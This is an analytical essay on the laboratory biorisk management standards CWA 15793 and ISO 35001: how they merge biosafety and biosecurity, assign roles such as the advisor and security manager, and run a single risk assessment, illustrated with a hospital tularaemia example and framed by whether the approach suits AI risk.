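# Integrated biorisk management standards: CWA 15793, ISO 35001 and the question of copying them for AI risk

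## Two kinds of laboratory risk and the standards that join them

Biorisk management is the work of keeping dangerous biological material, such as bacteria, viruses and toxins, from harming people, animals, plants or the environment. Much of it happens in laboratories, which collect, grow and store such material. For example, a hospital laboratory may keep tubes of *Brucella*, the bacterium that causes brucellosis, in a freezer. A tube could leak by accident and infect the worker who picks it up, or someone could steal the same tube.

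*High-Containment Microbiology Laboratories in Europe* (Kallings and Summermatter, 2012) lists a very similar accident, in which a broken centrifuge tube caused 12 cases of brucellosis in Italy in 2000.

Two voluntary international documents place both kinds of event under one management system. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN, from its French name) published the first, CWA 15793, in 2008 and renewed it in 2011. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the second, ISO 35001, in 2019.

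AI developers face a comparable pair of risks. An AI system can cause unintended harm, and a person can misuse it or steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whether developers should manage these risks together, as the laboratory standards do, depends on how the laboratory approach works and what it has achieved.

### Biosafety, biosecurity and biorisk

CEN's *Laboratory biorisk management* (2011), the renewed text of CWA 15793, defines biosafety as the containment principles, technologies and practices that prevent unintentional exposure to biological agents and toxins, or their accidental release. It defines biosecurity as protection of, control over and accountability for the same agents and toxins, to prevent their loss, theft, misuse, diversion or deliberate release, or unauthorized access to them. ISO's *Biorisk management for laboratories and other related organisations*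 (2019), the text of ISO 35001, keeps this division but describes practices and controls that "reduce the risk" of these events rather than prevent them. ISO's wording is more realistic, since no laboratory can eliminate the chance of a dropped tube.

In Burns, Byers and colleagues' *Biosafety professionals as stakeholders in the BTWC* (2011), Gary Burns, then biosafety and biosecurity manager at the drug company AstraZeneca, described biosafety as protecting people and the environment from biological agents, and biosecurity as protecting the agents from people who would use them to cause harm. He also thought effective biosecurity was virtually impossible without effective biosafety. This is plausible for stored samples, because a laboratory that does not know which tubes it holds, or who handles them, will not notice that one is missing.

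The third term, biorisk, covers both. CEN defined it as the combined probability and severity of harm from a biological agent or toxin. The causes appear only in a note below the definition, which lists unintentional exposure, accidental release, loss, theft, misuse, diversion, unauthorised access and intentional release. ISO reworded the definition in its house style, as an "effect of uncertainty" expressed through consequences and likelihood, and widened the source to include any material that may contain agents or toxins, such as blood or tissue. It kept the list of causes almost word for word, again in a note.

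An infected worker and a stolen tube therefore both count towards biorisk. Loss, one of the listed sources of harm, can be a matter of safety or security. When a tube is missing from the freezer, someone may have mislabelled it, thrown it away or stolen it, and the laboratory has to start looking before it knows which. CEN joins the two kinds of risk in its policy clause as well as in the notes, by requiring top management to sign a single policy that commits the organisation to reducing the risk of both unintentional and intentional release. ISO added a distinction missing from CEN's list of terms, between a hazard, which implies no intention, and a threat, which in biosecurity means people with the motive, means and opportunity to cause harm.

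Both documents exclude the wider meanings that "biosecurity" has elsewhere. Farmers and vets have long used the word for keeping disease away from places where animals live, as Kallings and Summermatter point out, and governments use it for keeping foreign pests and plants out of a country. CEN and ISO each added a note to the definition that excludes national or regional measures against the spread of invasive species and pathogens, which leaves only biological material held by an organisation. CEN counted animal facilities and manufacturing plants as laboratories for this purpose, and ISO included organisations that only store, transport or dispose of hazardous material. ISO left out laboratories that test food or animal feed for microbes, and also the risks of genetically modified crops in agriculture.

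### Containment levels and management systems

Containment levels are four grades of laboratory design and practice, often written BSL-1 to BSL-4 (for "biosafety level"). More dangerous work requires a higher level. A level 1 laboratory is an ordinary room with good hygiene. At level 4, staff work in sealed suits or handle the material through gloves fixed into a closed cabinet.

Readers easily confuse risk groups, which describe microbes, with containment levels, which describe laboratories. ISO's *Implementation guidance for biorisk management for laboratories and other related organizations* (2026), a guide to ISO 35001, sets out four risk groups. Microbes in group 1 are unlikely to cause disease. Those in group 3 usually cause serious disease but do not ordinarily pass from one infected individual to another, while those in group 4 do pass readily and usually have no effective treatment.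 A laboratory normally starts from the microbe's risk group and then chooses a containment level for the work it plans to do.

The levels are not applied uniformly. Between 2006 and 2008 a European consortium sent questionnaires to 319 laboratories at levels 3 and 4, and 98 replied. Kallings and Summermatter found that level 3 laboratories across the European Union did not work to a comparable standard and that countries used a large range of terms for the levels. Some countries automatically placed any laboratory working with foot-and-mouth disease virus at level 4. Fewer than half of the respondents answered to a biosafety committee. These figures are rough because so few laboratories replied, and those that did not may well have been worse organised than those that did.

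Containment levels also deal mainly with escape. Sealed walls and filtered air do little to stop an employee with a valid pass from stealing material. The same survey found that many facilities had some biosecurity controls, but these were often only physical and not based on a specific risk assessment. It also found that facilities paid less attention to information security and to people with authorised access.

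CEN based its agreement on a management system rather than on containment levels or risk groups, although it described those as compatible with the agreement. ISO defines a management system as the connected parts of an organisation that set policies and objectives, and the processes for reaching them. The best-known management system standards are ISO 9001 for quality and ISO 14001 for environmental management. Each follows the Plan-Do-Check-Act cycle, in which an organisation sets goals, carries out the work, measures the results, corrects the system and starts again. For the freezer, a technical specification might fix the grade of the lock and the material of the tubes. Under a management system standard, the laboratory must decide who is responsible for the freezer, assess what could go wrong with it, choose the lock and tubes accordingly and check later that the choice worked.

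CEN wanted requirements that any organisation handling biological agents could meet, whatever its size and whichever agents it held, and a single technical specification could hardly suit both a village clinic and a vaccine factory. The agreement is therefore "performance-based", meaning that the organisation must show that it has put suitable and validated procedures in place. Because of this, the layout separates requirements from advice. Requirements appear in boxes and use the word "shall". Notes outside the boxes offer advice using "should", "may" and "can", and CEN states that nothing in them is a requirement. The box on hazards, for example, contains one sentence, which obliges the organisation to identify and document the hazards of proposed work. The notes then suggest where to look, such as facility drawings and surveys of past accidents.

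This flexibility has drawbacks. *Measures to strengthen international biosafety and biosecurity practices* (2026) criticises ISO 35001 for giving little guidance on how to quantify risk or on how well different protective measures work. Two laboratories can both follow the standard and protect their freezers quite differently. CEN conceded that small organisations might struggle to understand and apply its own text.

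CEN took or adapted many of the definitions in CWA 15793, including those of hazard, audit and risk assessment, from OHSAS 18001, an occupational health and safety standard. It therefore used a framework designed to prevent worker injuries to cover theft and sabotage as well. ISO partly corrected for this in ISO 35001 by taking its definition of threat from a supply-chain security standard.

### Who wanted one document, and why

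CEN's drafters worked mainly from two World Health Organization (WHO) books: the third edition of the *Laboratory biosafety manual* (2004), which is mostly about accidents, and *Biorisk Management: Laboratory Biosecurity Guidance* (2006), which is about theft and misuse. WHO still covers the two subjects in separate books, so a merged management system evidently does not require merged technical advice. According to the EU Global Threats programme (2024), the fourth edition of the manual dates from 2020, and WHO has since updated the biosecurity guidance as a companion to it.

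The initiative for a single standard came from the European and American biosafety associations, which represent laboratory safety professionals, and from Det Norske Veritas (DNV), a Norwegian foundation whose business includes auditing and certification. Stephen McAdam of DNV explained their reasons in *The Laboratory Biorisk Management Standard* (McAdam, 2009), presented to a meeting on the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. He said that laboratories already had many standards, guidelines and codes, but these were often technical, prescriptive and national or regional. Other hazardous industries had moved to management systems. Laboratories also needed a way to assure the world that they were controlling their risks.

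In the article by Burns and colleagues, Teck Mean Chua, then president of the Asia-Pacific Biosafety Association, said that communities just starting to organise their biosafety and biosecurity often received conflicting advice. Chua also noted that developed countries had begun to debate controls on research open to misuse, while developing countries were still working on the fundamentals. One document for both audiences would have to cover the basics of handling a tube as well as the risk of theft.

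McAdam justified the merger only briefly, saying that biosafety and biosecurity are closely interlinked and that managing both effectively takes common systems. The slides contain no data to support this, and DNV stood to gain from a standard that auditors could certify. Roller (2010) took the opposite view in a January 2010 letter for the German life science association VBIO, arguing for a strict separation of biosafety from biosecurity. Roller also held that advanced research does not lend itself to standardisation and saw no benefit for biosecurity in having outsiders certify university laboratories. Neither side could point to much experience, since the agreement was then under two years old.

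CEN ran the drafting as its Workshop 31, with the Dutch standards institute as secretariat and WHO among the participants. McAdam counted 72 participants from 24 countries and consultation with more than 2,000 organisations and individuals. CEN's 2011 foreword gives 76 participants, also from 24 countries, and 33 other stakeholders who sent comments. CEN does not explain the difference, which may come from the renewal. The foreword lists the workshop's members as responsible for its funding but gives no sums or individual payers, so the people who wanted the document also paid for it, wrote it and approved it.

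### The weak status of a workshop agreement

CWA 15793 carried less authority than a formal standard mainly because it was a CEN Workshop Agreement, a document that a temporary group of interested parties drafts and adopts among themselves. A European Standard goes through a permanent technical committee, and every national member of CEN must then adopt it. For a workshop agreement, the national members endorse only the procedure. CEN therefore printed on the cover of CWA 15793 that it can "in no way be held as being an official standard".

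The 2008 edition was titled *Laboratory biorisk management standard*. When the workshop renewed it in 2011, it made no technical changes, but at the national members' request it replaced the word "standard" with "CWA" or "Agreement" wherever appropriate and dropped it from the title.

Workshop agreements are quick to produce, but they expire. Under CEN's current rules, an agreement is valid for three years and CEN can confirm it for three more, after which its Technical Board decides on withdrawal. *CEN/CENELEC Workshop Agreements* (2020), a guide from CEN and its sister body for electrical standards, describes the format as a step towards a European Standard for subjects that are not yet settled enough for one. The guide allowed CEN workshops to address safety if they held a public comment phase. The current rules exclude safety and send any proposal about management systems to the Technical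 Board, so Workshop 31, whose subject was a management system for safety, probably could not start today.

Governments still referred to the agreement. In its 2009 action plan on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear security, the European Commission wanted facilities that hold high-risk agents to consider implementing CWA 15793, WHO's biosecurity guidance or a national equivalent. This wording was mild, and stricter national rules took precedence. The agreement itself also puts compliance with the law ahead of compliance with its own requirements.

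### From the agreement to ISO 35001

By 2011 the agreement had a known end date, and its supporters were looking for something more permanent. Belgium's *Biorisk management standards and their role in BTWC implementation* (2011), a paper for that year's review of the Biological Weapons Convention, called for a global standard that auditors could certify laboratories against. Belgium argued, partly on commercial grounds, that accreditation and certification are market activities and that a worldwide standard would make them profitable. It conceded that such standards could not stop a determined state from acquiring a biological weapon and did not relieve governments of the duty to make laws.

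The conference did not adopt that call. Its final report only noted the value of national measures to "implement voluntary management standards on biosafety and biosecurity". In *Increasing assurance under the BTWC through biorisk management standards* (The Trench, 2020), Jean Pascal Zanders, a disarmament researcher who had pressed Belgium to take up the treaty's lack of verification, credits that line with prompting ISO to act. Zanders had hoped for much more, namely tools for verifying the treaty.

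The expiry date of CWA 15793 was probably at least as important. The biosafety associations had their own reasons to want a successor, regardless of what the diplomats wrote. In *An Analysis of Options for the Future Evolution of International Laboratory Biorisk Management Standards*, Brodsky (2013), of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, told American biosafety professionals that the CWA would lapse in September 2014. Brodsky compared an ISO document, a European Standard, two routes through American standards bodies, another extension and a guidance document from an international organisation, and concluded that further standardisation based on the CWA was warranted.

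ISO gave the work to Technical Committee 212, which deals with clinical laboratory testing, and published ISO 35001 in November 2019. Unlike the CWA, it is a full International Standard from a permanent committee on which ISO's national member bodies have the right to sit, but it is no more legally binding. Patty Olinger, who convened the working group, described it in EVS's *Improve biosecurity with a risk management* (2020), an article from the Estonian standards body, as the first standard to harmonise the various national and regional ones. The British Standards Institution's catalogue still lists CEN's 2011 text of the CWA as current, years after it should have lapsed.

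ISO has amended the 2019 text once. The one-page amendment, added in February 2024, requires organisations to consider whether climate change is relevant to their biorisk management. It does not address the relation between biosafety and biosecurity.

The larger addition came in January 2026 with the Technical Specification ISO/TS 7446, the implementation guide that contains the risk groups. The guide adds no requirements to ISO 35001, but at 139 pages it is more than five times as long as the standard. ISO justified the project by calling such guidance "seriously needed", since management systems that start from risk assessment were still fairly new to laboratories. The guide draws on an expired 2012 CEN guide to CWA 15793, so some of its advice is more than a decade old.

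ISO is now revising ISO 35001. On 28 November 2025 it moved the 2019 edition to stage 90.92, its code for a standard due for revision, and registered a second edition as a project. The working group first met on 20 March 2026. In June 2026 ISO's project page still listed the new edition at stage 20.00, the start of the preparatory phase. ABSA International (2026), as the American biosafety association is now called, expects publication no later than November 2028. Until then, laboratories continue to follow the 2019 edition, with its single definition of biorisk.

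## Who is responsible: policy, roles and the improvement cycle

A laboratory that treats accidents and theft as one risk still has to decide who manages it. CWA 15793 and ISO 35001 both divide the work among roles, from the head of the organisation down to the scientist who plans the experiments. Suppose the hospital laboratory with the *Brucella* freezer wants to start growing *Francisella tularensis*, the bacterium that causes tularaemia. Breathing in a few of the bacteria can infect a person, and the United States and the Soviet Union both developed the microbe as a weapon, so the laboratory has reason to worry about both spills and theft. The request is easiest to follow in CWA 15793, which describes more of the roles than ISO 35001 does.

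### Approving work with a new pathogen

Top management must have signed the single policy on unintentional and intentional release before anyone approves the request. In CEN's wording, only the commitment on intentional release mentions an "acceptable level" of risk and the assessments and controls needed to reach it. That commitment is more specific about the work involved, but it doesn't cover all of biosecurity because it leaves out theft and diversion. Management also promises that biorisk management will take precedence over every operational requirement except health and safety, so pressure from a research sponsor does not justify a poor lock or a faulty safety cabinet.

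Ultimate responsibility stays with top management, such as the chief executive or director general, who must define everyone's role and provide the resources. They designate a senior manager to oversee the system. This manager provides staff and equipment for "safe and secure operation", reports to top management on performance and sets up audits. CEN treats safety and security together at this level, and advises that the senior manager should be able to allocate resources independently of the needs of the research. In the example, this person would pay for sealed centrifuge buckets and a better freezer lock, even if the scientists would rather spend the money on experiments.

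The scientific manager, often a head of department or principal investigator, plans the work and prepares the request. This is the only role for which CEN sets separate duties on biosafety and biosecurity. The scientific manager must ensure that a risk assessment for each has been carried out, reviewed and approved, and that the controls are in place. The manager must also admit only competent and authorised people to the laboratory and tell staff at risk what the assessments found.

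The biorisk management committee then reviews the request. CEN requires the committee to be independent, with a senior chair, written terms of reference and a range of expertise suited to the work. The committee must record the issues it handles and follow each agreed action through to completion. In a note, CEN says the committee should approve new work, but it requires only that the organisation set criteria for work that needs prior approval. CEN also advises in the note, but does not require, that members may include the security manager, the scientific manager, the advisor and an occupational health professional. A committee of microbiologists and a nurse could therefore approve the tularaemia work without anyone from security, although an auditor might object that its expertise was too narrow.

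Sandia National Laboratories' *Biorisk Management Manual* (2024), a template that laboratories can adapt, is stricter on both points. It requires the committee to approve a documented risk assessment before any work with hazardous biological material starts, and it makes the security manager a core member of the committee.

CEN requires every organisation to have a security manager. The requirement is one sentence long and leaves the duties to the rest of the agreement. In a note, CEN adds that this person should know laboratory security in depth, contribute to the risk assessment, work with the advisor and put proportionate security measures in place. CEN prescribes no reporting line for the security manager and no power over the work. It treats the facilities manager and the animal care manager the same way, but gives the advisor much more authority.

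### The advisor's independence and the power to stop work

The biorisk management advisor helps the laboratory understand its risks and checks that it has dealt with them. CEN has the advisor report directly to the responsible senior manager rather than through the scientist whose work is in question. The advisor must also be independent of the people who carry out the research programme and have delegated authority to stop work when this is considered necessary. CEN does not limit the grounds for stopping work, so the advisor could halt the tularaemia work over a leaking centrifuge or a tube that nobody can account for. In its notes, CEN also wants ordinary workers to have authority to stop work that looks unsafe or insecure.

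The advisor's independence has limits. The advisor is an employee or contractor of the organisation, and management delegates the power to stop work and can presumably take it back. Whoever runs the research remains responsible for managing the risk. CDC's *Leadership* (2024) is the transcript of a training session at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In it, Joseph Kozlovac, the biosafety officer of the US Department of Agriculture's research service, who helped develop the guidance for ISO 35001, said that biosafety officers "lead from the second chair". He explained that they support the organisation without controlling it, and that their programmes fail if top management does not back them. One participant reported the opposite problem, that colleagues saw biosafety as the officer's responsibility rather than something they could all change.

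The advisor's power to stop work is easily lost when an organisation rewrites the role. Sandia National Laboratories adapted its list of roles from the WHO biosafety manual and ISO 35001. Its advisor reports to top management, one level higher than CEN requires, but the description does not mention stopping work. The list of functions in a January 2024 draft of *Competence requirements for biorisk management advisors* (ISO, 2024) does not mention it either. A laboratory that copied only these lists would have an advisor who could object to the tularaemia work but not halt it.

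### One role with two possible names

CEN notes that organisations may call the advisor a biosafety officer, a biosecurity officer or a biorisk manager, depending on national guidelines and local tradition. If one advisor covers both safety and security, staff can report a missing tube without first working out why it is missing. The advisor also sees both risk assessments and can notice when they rely on the same inventory. One post is also easier for a small laboratory to fund than two.

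The two titles usually describe people with different training, though. Someone who knows how tularaemia spreads may not know how to vet a job applicant, judge whether a threat is serious, protect a database or work with the police. CEN defines the advisor as a person with expertise in the organisation's biohazards, but does not require expertise in the people who might misuse them. CEN's companion agreement on the skills for this kind of work is titled *Biosafety Professional Competence* (2011).

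ISO later chose the more neutral title of biorisk management advisor, but the content still leans towards safety. In the 2024 draft, ISO's example job titles for advisors include six built on "biosafety" or "biological safety" and one built on "biosecurity". Advisors must understand the biological material and its hazards. They must also understand threats and how to reduce them, but a note lists security with chemical and radiation safety as related subjects in which an organisation can also require basic knowledge. In the published version, ISO (2024) groups the general competences under seven headings, such as "Controls and containment" and "Operation and safe practices", none of which is about security.

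WHO's *Laboratory biosecurity guidance* (2024) is devoted to security, but it relies on an institutional biosafety committee and a biosafety officer, whom WHO defines as the person overseeing biosafety "(and possibly biosecurity)". Like CEN, WHO accepts "biosecurity officer" as another name for the same person.

CEN and ISO both allow more than one advisor, which offers a way around the problem. CEN writes of "individual(s)", and ISO states in its draft that an organisation can need several advisors, each with only some of the competences. A larger laboratory could therefore appoint its security specialist as a second advisor. Under CEN's rules, the specialist would then have a direct reporting line and the authority to stop work, both of which the security manager lacks.

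### Plan-Do-Check-Act for a centrifuge and a freezer

After the committee approves the tularaemia work, the laboratory has to keep checking that its arrangements hold. The Plan-Do-Check-Act cycle is meant to work the same way for safety risks, such as an accident with the centrifuge, and security risks, such as a deliberate act involving the stock of frozen tubes.

For the centrifuge, planning means recognising that a tube can break while spinning and release bacteria into the air, deciding whether that risk is acceptable and choosing controls such as sealed buckets. In the "do" step, staff learn the procedure and work under close supervision until they have shown they can follow it. Checking includes inspecting the machine and recording breakages, even those that harm nobody. If a tube breaks, a trained investigator looks for the root cause, and the laboratory changes the tubes or the procedure.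 Top management then considers the results when it reviews the whole system, which CEN recommends doing at least once a year.

For the frozen stock, planning means deciding who has a legitimate need for access to the tubes and the minimum number of tubes the laboratory can keep. Staff then number the tubes, record every transfer and restrict access to the detailed inventory. Someone compares the tubes with the records at set intervals based on the risk. If a tube is missing, the laboratory investigates, involves the police where appropriate and, if it suspects an employee, can cancel passes and change access codes. Management considers the loss and the response in the same review as the broken centrifuge tube.

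The improvement cycle works better for accidents, such as those with a centrifuge, than for theft. Most laboratories have enough small accidents to learn from, while theft is rare and thieves try to hide it. A year without a missing tube is therefore weak evidence of good security. CEN partly makes up for this by requiring security drills as part of emergency exercises. It also recommends unannounced inventory audits and tests of the whole physical security system, including the people who run it. These measures give laboratories something to learn from without a real theft.

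The advice on learning from events gives more attention to safety than to security. CEN requires procedures for investigating accidents and incidents, and notes that these may include "events of exposure and accidental release". It does not mention theft there, although it suggests that security professionals may need to coordinate with law enforcement. The diagram of the cycle in ISO's 2026 guide lists audits, reviews, accidents, incidents and occupational health under "check", but nothing specific to security. Theft is still an incident, so neither document excludes it, but staff who base their reporting forms on these examples will probably think of spills first.

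CEN and ISO otherwise describe the cycle in much the same way. In 2019 ISO moved corrective action from the "check" step, where CEN had it, to "act". ISO's 2026 guide returns to CEN's wording. The difference matters little to laboratories, which have to correct faults under either version.

### What happened to the security manager

ISO 35001 gives only five roles their own clause: top management, senior management, the biorisk management committee, the advisor and scientific management. CEN's security manager does not have one, but neither do the occupational health professional, the facilities manager or the animal care manager, so ISO did not single out security.

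ISO 35001 keeps most of these subjects as tasks. It has a clause on a worker health programme and others on maintenance and on starting up and closing facilities. It covers security in separate clauses on physical security, information security, the personal security of staff, and transport. The hospital must still protect its freezer, but the standard has no clause devoted to the person who should be in charge of protecting it.

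ISO 35001 may name fewer specialist roles than CWA 15793 because it had to fit with ISO's other management standards. In slides on the history of the standard, Sandia National Laboratories describes ISO 35001 as principally based on CWA 15793 but designed to be consistent with ISO's standards for environmental management and occupational health and safety. Those standards leave most specialist posts to the organisation. This does not fully explain the choice, since ISO kept the committee and the advisor, which most laboratories already know as the biosafety committee and the biosafety officer.

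The 2026 guide, ISO/TS 7446, does not bring back the security manager as a separate role. It describes the same five roles in more detail and covers security by topic, adding a section on the security risks of the inventory. The guide adds no requirements, so it could not have made the post compulsory. According to the slides from Sandia National Laboratories, the drafters originally planned to include an annex of guidance in ISO 35001 but postponed it for lack of time.

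Experienced users can fill the gap themselves. Sandia National Laboratories kept a security manager in its template even though it was working from ISO's list. When participants at an earlier session in the CDC series were asked who could help match an existing system to ISO 35001, their suggestions included security managers. However, the duties in Sandia's template are limited to securing the buildings and grounds, watching surveillance equipment, guarding entrances and checking visitors, none of which would stop a staff member from stealing.

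Less experienced users may follow the list as it stands. *Implementation of a Biorisk Management System in Armenia for ISO 35001:2019 Certification* describes a laboratory that already had a biosafety committee writing its procedures. On leadership, the review recommended defining the duties of senior management, setting up a biorisk management committee with rules to protect its members' independence, defining the advisor's role, and defining the duties of scientific management. These recommendations match four of ISO's five roles, and neither list includes a security manager. This is one case, and the laboratory may have dealt with security elsewhere, but it shows how a laboratory that treats the list as a checklist can easily leave out a post that the list omits.

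### Whether security becomes subordinate to safety

The tilt towards safety began with where CEN placed the system within the organisation. CEN advises organisations to state their biorisk management policy as part of their health, safety and environment policy, and allows them to merge the two completely. Like CEN, ISO took definitions from occupational safety. It also adapted its diagram of the whole system from ISO 45001, its standard for preventing work injuries.

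This has some benefits for security. A health and safety department usually has a budget, a routine of inspections and legal duties that managers take seriously. A laboratory that has never thought about theft will at least have it on the agenda. In places, CEN and ISO also give biosecurity proper attention. CEN has requirements on staff reliability, physical security and sensitive information, and ISO asks top management to communicate both biosafety and biosecurity policy. The drawback is that the people who run the system will mostly have learned their work by dealing with accidents.

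In *The Making of a Biosafety Officer*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, an officer with 28 years' experience lists explosions, fires, spills, needlesticks, eye contamination, accidental releases, and lost or unaccounted-for inventory. Only the last might involve theft. The list may simply reflect that accidents are much more common, in which case it is reasonable to spend most of the time on them. But rare events with severe consequences are easy to neglect when routine problems fill the day.

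Some practitioners' remarks suggest that the merger of biosafety and biosecurity was a takeover of one by the other, though practitioners seldom describe it that way. In the CDC session, Kozlovac admitted to switching between "biosafety" and "biorisk" out of long habit. When Kozlovac asked what people would change about their workplace culture, one participant wanted to bring biosecurity more into daily operations and risk assessments.

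More broadly, Global Code of Conduct's *International Best Practices regarding Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2018) finds that common concepts of risk management had emerged for safety, while security still had no standard international approach, even at the level of concepts. CWA 15793 was then ten years old, so covering both subjects in one document had evidently not given security a method of its own. ISO 35001 came after this assessment, and whether it has improved matters depends largely on how laboratories assess deliberate acts.

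The best defence of the merger is that many laboratories can barely staff one system. *Analysis of Bio-Risk Management System Implementation in Indonesian Higher Education Laboratory* found that none of the university laboratories it examined had set up a biorisk management system, and that leadership was among the weakest areas. Richer countries also have shortages. *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps*, a survey of US biosafety professionals, pointed to a need for adequate staffing and resources for high-risk research, and found that financial support varied significantly between types of organisation. Centre for Global Science and Epistemic Justice's *Repositioning Biosafety From a Compliance Burden to National Strategic Infrastructure* (2026) adds that institutions often treat biosafety as an overly burdensome compliance requirement. A separate security system, with its own policy,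 committee and audits, would probably meet the same resistance.

This argument supports having one system, but not having only one kind of expert in it. A hospital usually has security staff already, and joining the committee would take them a few meetings a year. CEN also lets one person hold several roles in a small organisation if management considers conflicts of interest. The requirement that the advisor be independent restricts this more than the security post does. The head of a three-person laboratory cannot act as advisor on their own research and would have to find someone outside, such as a consultant or a colleague from another department.

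If a small laboratory cannot meet a requirement, CEN allows it to exclude that requirement and explain why. The laboratory can then claim conformity only if the exclusion does not affect its ability to control biorisk. A village clinic that destroys its samples after testing might reasonably leave out the security manager, but a hospital that keeps tularaemia bacteria in its freezer could not.

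## One risk assessment for accidents and deliberate acts

The hospital has to assess the risks of the tularaemia work before the committee can approve it. CEN wants laboratories to be "proactive rather than reactive", so the hospital should finish the assessment before it grows the first culture. CEN lets the laboratory choose any suitable method, provided that staff record the results. The notes and a flow chart describe one possible method.

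### From describing the work to reviewing the controls

The flow chart starts with a description of the work. For the hospital, this would cover the rooms, the staff, the volume of culture, the steps that use the centrifuge, and the storage and disposal of the tubes. Assessors need nearly all of these facts to assess the risks of both accidents and theft. A larger culture, for example, makes a spill worse and a small theft harder to notice.

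The laboratory then identifies the hazards. CEN's examples include a fire, pipetting and the biological agent itself. Something counts as a hazard however unlikely it is to cause harm. CEN suggests involving the whole work team, which makes sense because the people at the bench know what tends to go wrong. The hospital's list would include the bacteria, the centrifuge and any step that throws fine droplets into the air.

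Next, the laboratory determines the risk from each hazard. CEN gives no rule for combining probability and severity, the two parts of its definition of risk, but people usually multiply them:

risk = probability of harm × severity of harm

If a leak happens once in ten years and infects two people each time, the expected harm is 0.2 infections a year. Few laboratories have figures this precise. CEN therefore suggests that they describe levels of likelihood and consequence in advance, for example in a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side, consequence along the other, and each square rated low, moderate or high risk. Other methods are also acceptable, whether they use words, rough scores or full calculations.

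The laboratory must then decide whether it accepts the risk. CEN counts this decision as part of the assessment and wants assessors to consider how good the existing controls are, but it sets no limit on acceptable risk. Sandia National Laboratories' *Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Technical Guidance Document*, written with the International Federation of Biosafety Associations, treats acceptability as a subjective value judgment. Factors such as the money available for controls, the local culture and whether the disease already occurs in the region can influence that judgment. Two hospitals could therefore agree on every fact about the tularaemia work and still reach different decisions.

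If the hospital accepts the risk, it can start the work and monitor the controls. Otherwise it writes an action plan. CEN wants the plan to state who is responsible, what staff and money are available, the timetable and how often someone will check progress. Once the controls are in place, the hospital assesses the risk that remains. If this is still too high, it has to add controls, revise the project or close it.

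The assessment also has to stay up to date. CEN recommends a new assessment or a review when a laboratory introduces a new agent, increases its volumes, rebuilds a room, changes a procedure or brings in unusual staffing, including contractors. Several of these changes affect the risk of theft as well as accidents, since a new contractor, for example, gains access to the building. The list omits changes in the threat itself, such as a dismissed employee with a grudge or a series of local break-ins. Sandia National Laboratories includes local, regional and national changes in the "threat environment" in its list of reasons to reassess.

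CEN's definition of a hazard covers any "source, situation, or act" that could cause harm, so a theft could count. But the examples and suggested sources of information in its risk assessment procedure, such as past accidents and data on hazardous materials, mostly concern accidents. The specific advice on theft comes about twenty pages later, in a note on physical security that lists what to consider in "security risk assessments", including theft, sabotage, break-ins, workplace violence and terrorism. The list also includes earthquakes, floods and power failures, which are not deliberate but can leave a building open to thieves. A laboratory that followed only the main procedure could easily miss this list.

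### Adding threats to hazards

ISO dealt with the omission at the first step of the procedure, replacing CEN's clause on hazard identification with clause 6.1.1 of ISO 35001, "Hazard and/or threat identification and analysis". The later steps of risk assessment, risk mitigation and performance evaluation have one clause each. ISO also removed the word "act" from the definition of a hazard, leaving only sources and situations. A deliberate act now falls under threat, which means the people with the motive, means and opportunity to carry it out.

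The change affects what the hospital has to find out. To list its hazards, it can look up how few tularaemia bacteria cause an infection and watch how staff use the centrifuge. To list its threats, it has to consider who has the motive, opportunity and ability to misuse the bacteria. A technician on the project has the opportunity to take a tube and the training to keep the bacteria alive, but probably has no motive. An outsider with a grudge against the hospital may have a motive, but has no pass and doesn't know how to handle a culture. Neither is a threat in ISO's sense without the missing elements. The hospital can greatly reduce opportunity by limiting access, but it can do much less about motive, which it may never learn of.

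Hazards also change more slowly than threats. The bacteria will be as infectious next year as they are now, but a trusted technician can become a threat after a week of trouble at work or home.

The distinction between hazards and threats is not always clear. The words "and/or" in ISO's heading could suggest that a laboratory may look at hazards alone. ISO's 2026 guide to the standard uses a clearer heading, "Hazard and threat identification and analysis". The guide also defines an insider threat as someone who uses authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to do harm. An unwitting insider, who might lend a colleague a pass or open a malicious email, intends no harm, so under ISO's own distinction the behaviour looks more like a hazard.

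Other guidance uses the word "threat" differently again. WHO defines it as a malicious intention together with the ability to cause harm. Sandia National Laboratories quotes an older WHO definition, in which a threat is a likelihood, but then uses the word for the adversaries. A laboratory that works from several documents should choose one meaning and write it down. Otherwise, an assessor may multiply by the likelihood twice, once as "threat" and once as "likelihood".

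### A leak and a theft on the same scale

Once both lists exist, a laboratory that takes "one risk assessment" literally will put them on the same matrix. Suppose the hospital scores likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two scores. The numbers in this example are invented.

In the first event, a tube breaks in the centrifuge and leaks, and a worker breathes in bacteria. The hospital gives this a likelihood of 3 and, because antibiotics can treat tularaemia, a severity of 3, for a score of 9. In the second event, an employee steals a tube to make other people ill. The hospital gives this a likelihood of 1 and a severity of 5, for a score of 5. On these scores, the hospital should deal with the leak first.

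The two likelihoods rest on very different evidence. Suppose the hospital has recorded six leaks in 20 years of similar work. If leaks happen at a steady rate, that rate is probably between about one in nine years and one in eighteen months. The range is wide, but the hospital knows that leaks happen. Suppose it knows of no thefts in the same 20 years. Under a common rule of thumb, the true rate after *n* years without an event could still be as high as about 3/*n* a year, with 95% confidence. Here that is 3/20, or roughly one theft every seven years. Even this limit assumes that the hospital would have noticed every theft and that the staff and the local situation have stayed much the same.

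So the records fit a theft that will never happen and also one that might happen several times in a career. Reasonable people could defend a likelihood of 1, 2 or 3, which gives these scores:

| Event | Likelihood | Severity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge leak | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Insider theft, low estimate | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Insider theft, middle estimate | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| Insider theft, high estimate | 3 | 5 | 15 |

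If the theft's likelihood score rises from 1 to 2, the theft ranks above the leak. A different assessor could guess 2 even if nothing in the laboratory had changed.

Multiplying the scores also treats a likelihood of 2 as twice a likelihood of 1, whereas many laboratories define the steps of such scales much more widely. If each step in likelihood means ten times as often, and each step in severity means ten times as much harm, the scores should be added, because multiplying powers of ten adds their exponents. The leak then scores 3 + 3 = 6 and the theft 1 + 5 = 6, so the two risks are equal even on the lowest estimate of theft. The leak originally ranked higher only because the scores were multiplied. CEN suggests dividing a grid into zones instead of multiplying, which avoids this mistake, but someone still has to decide where the zones begin.

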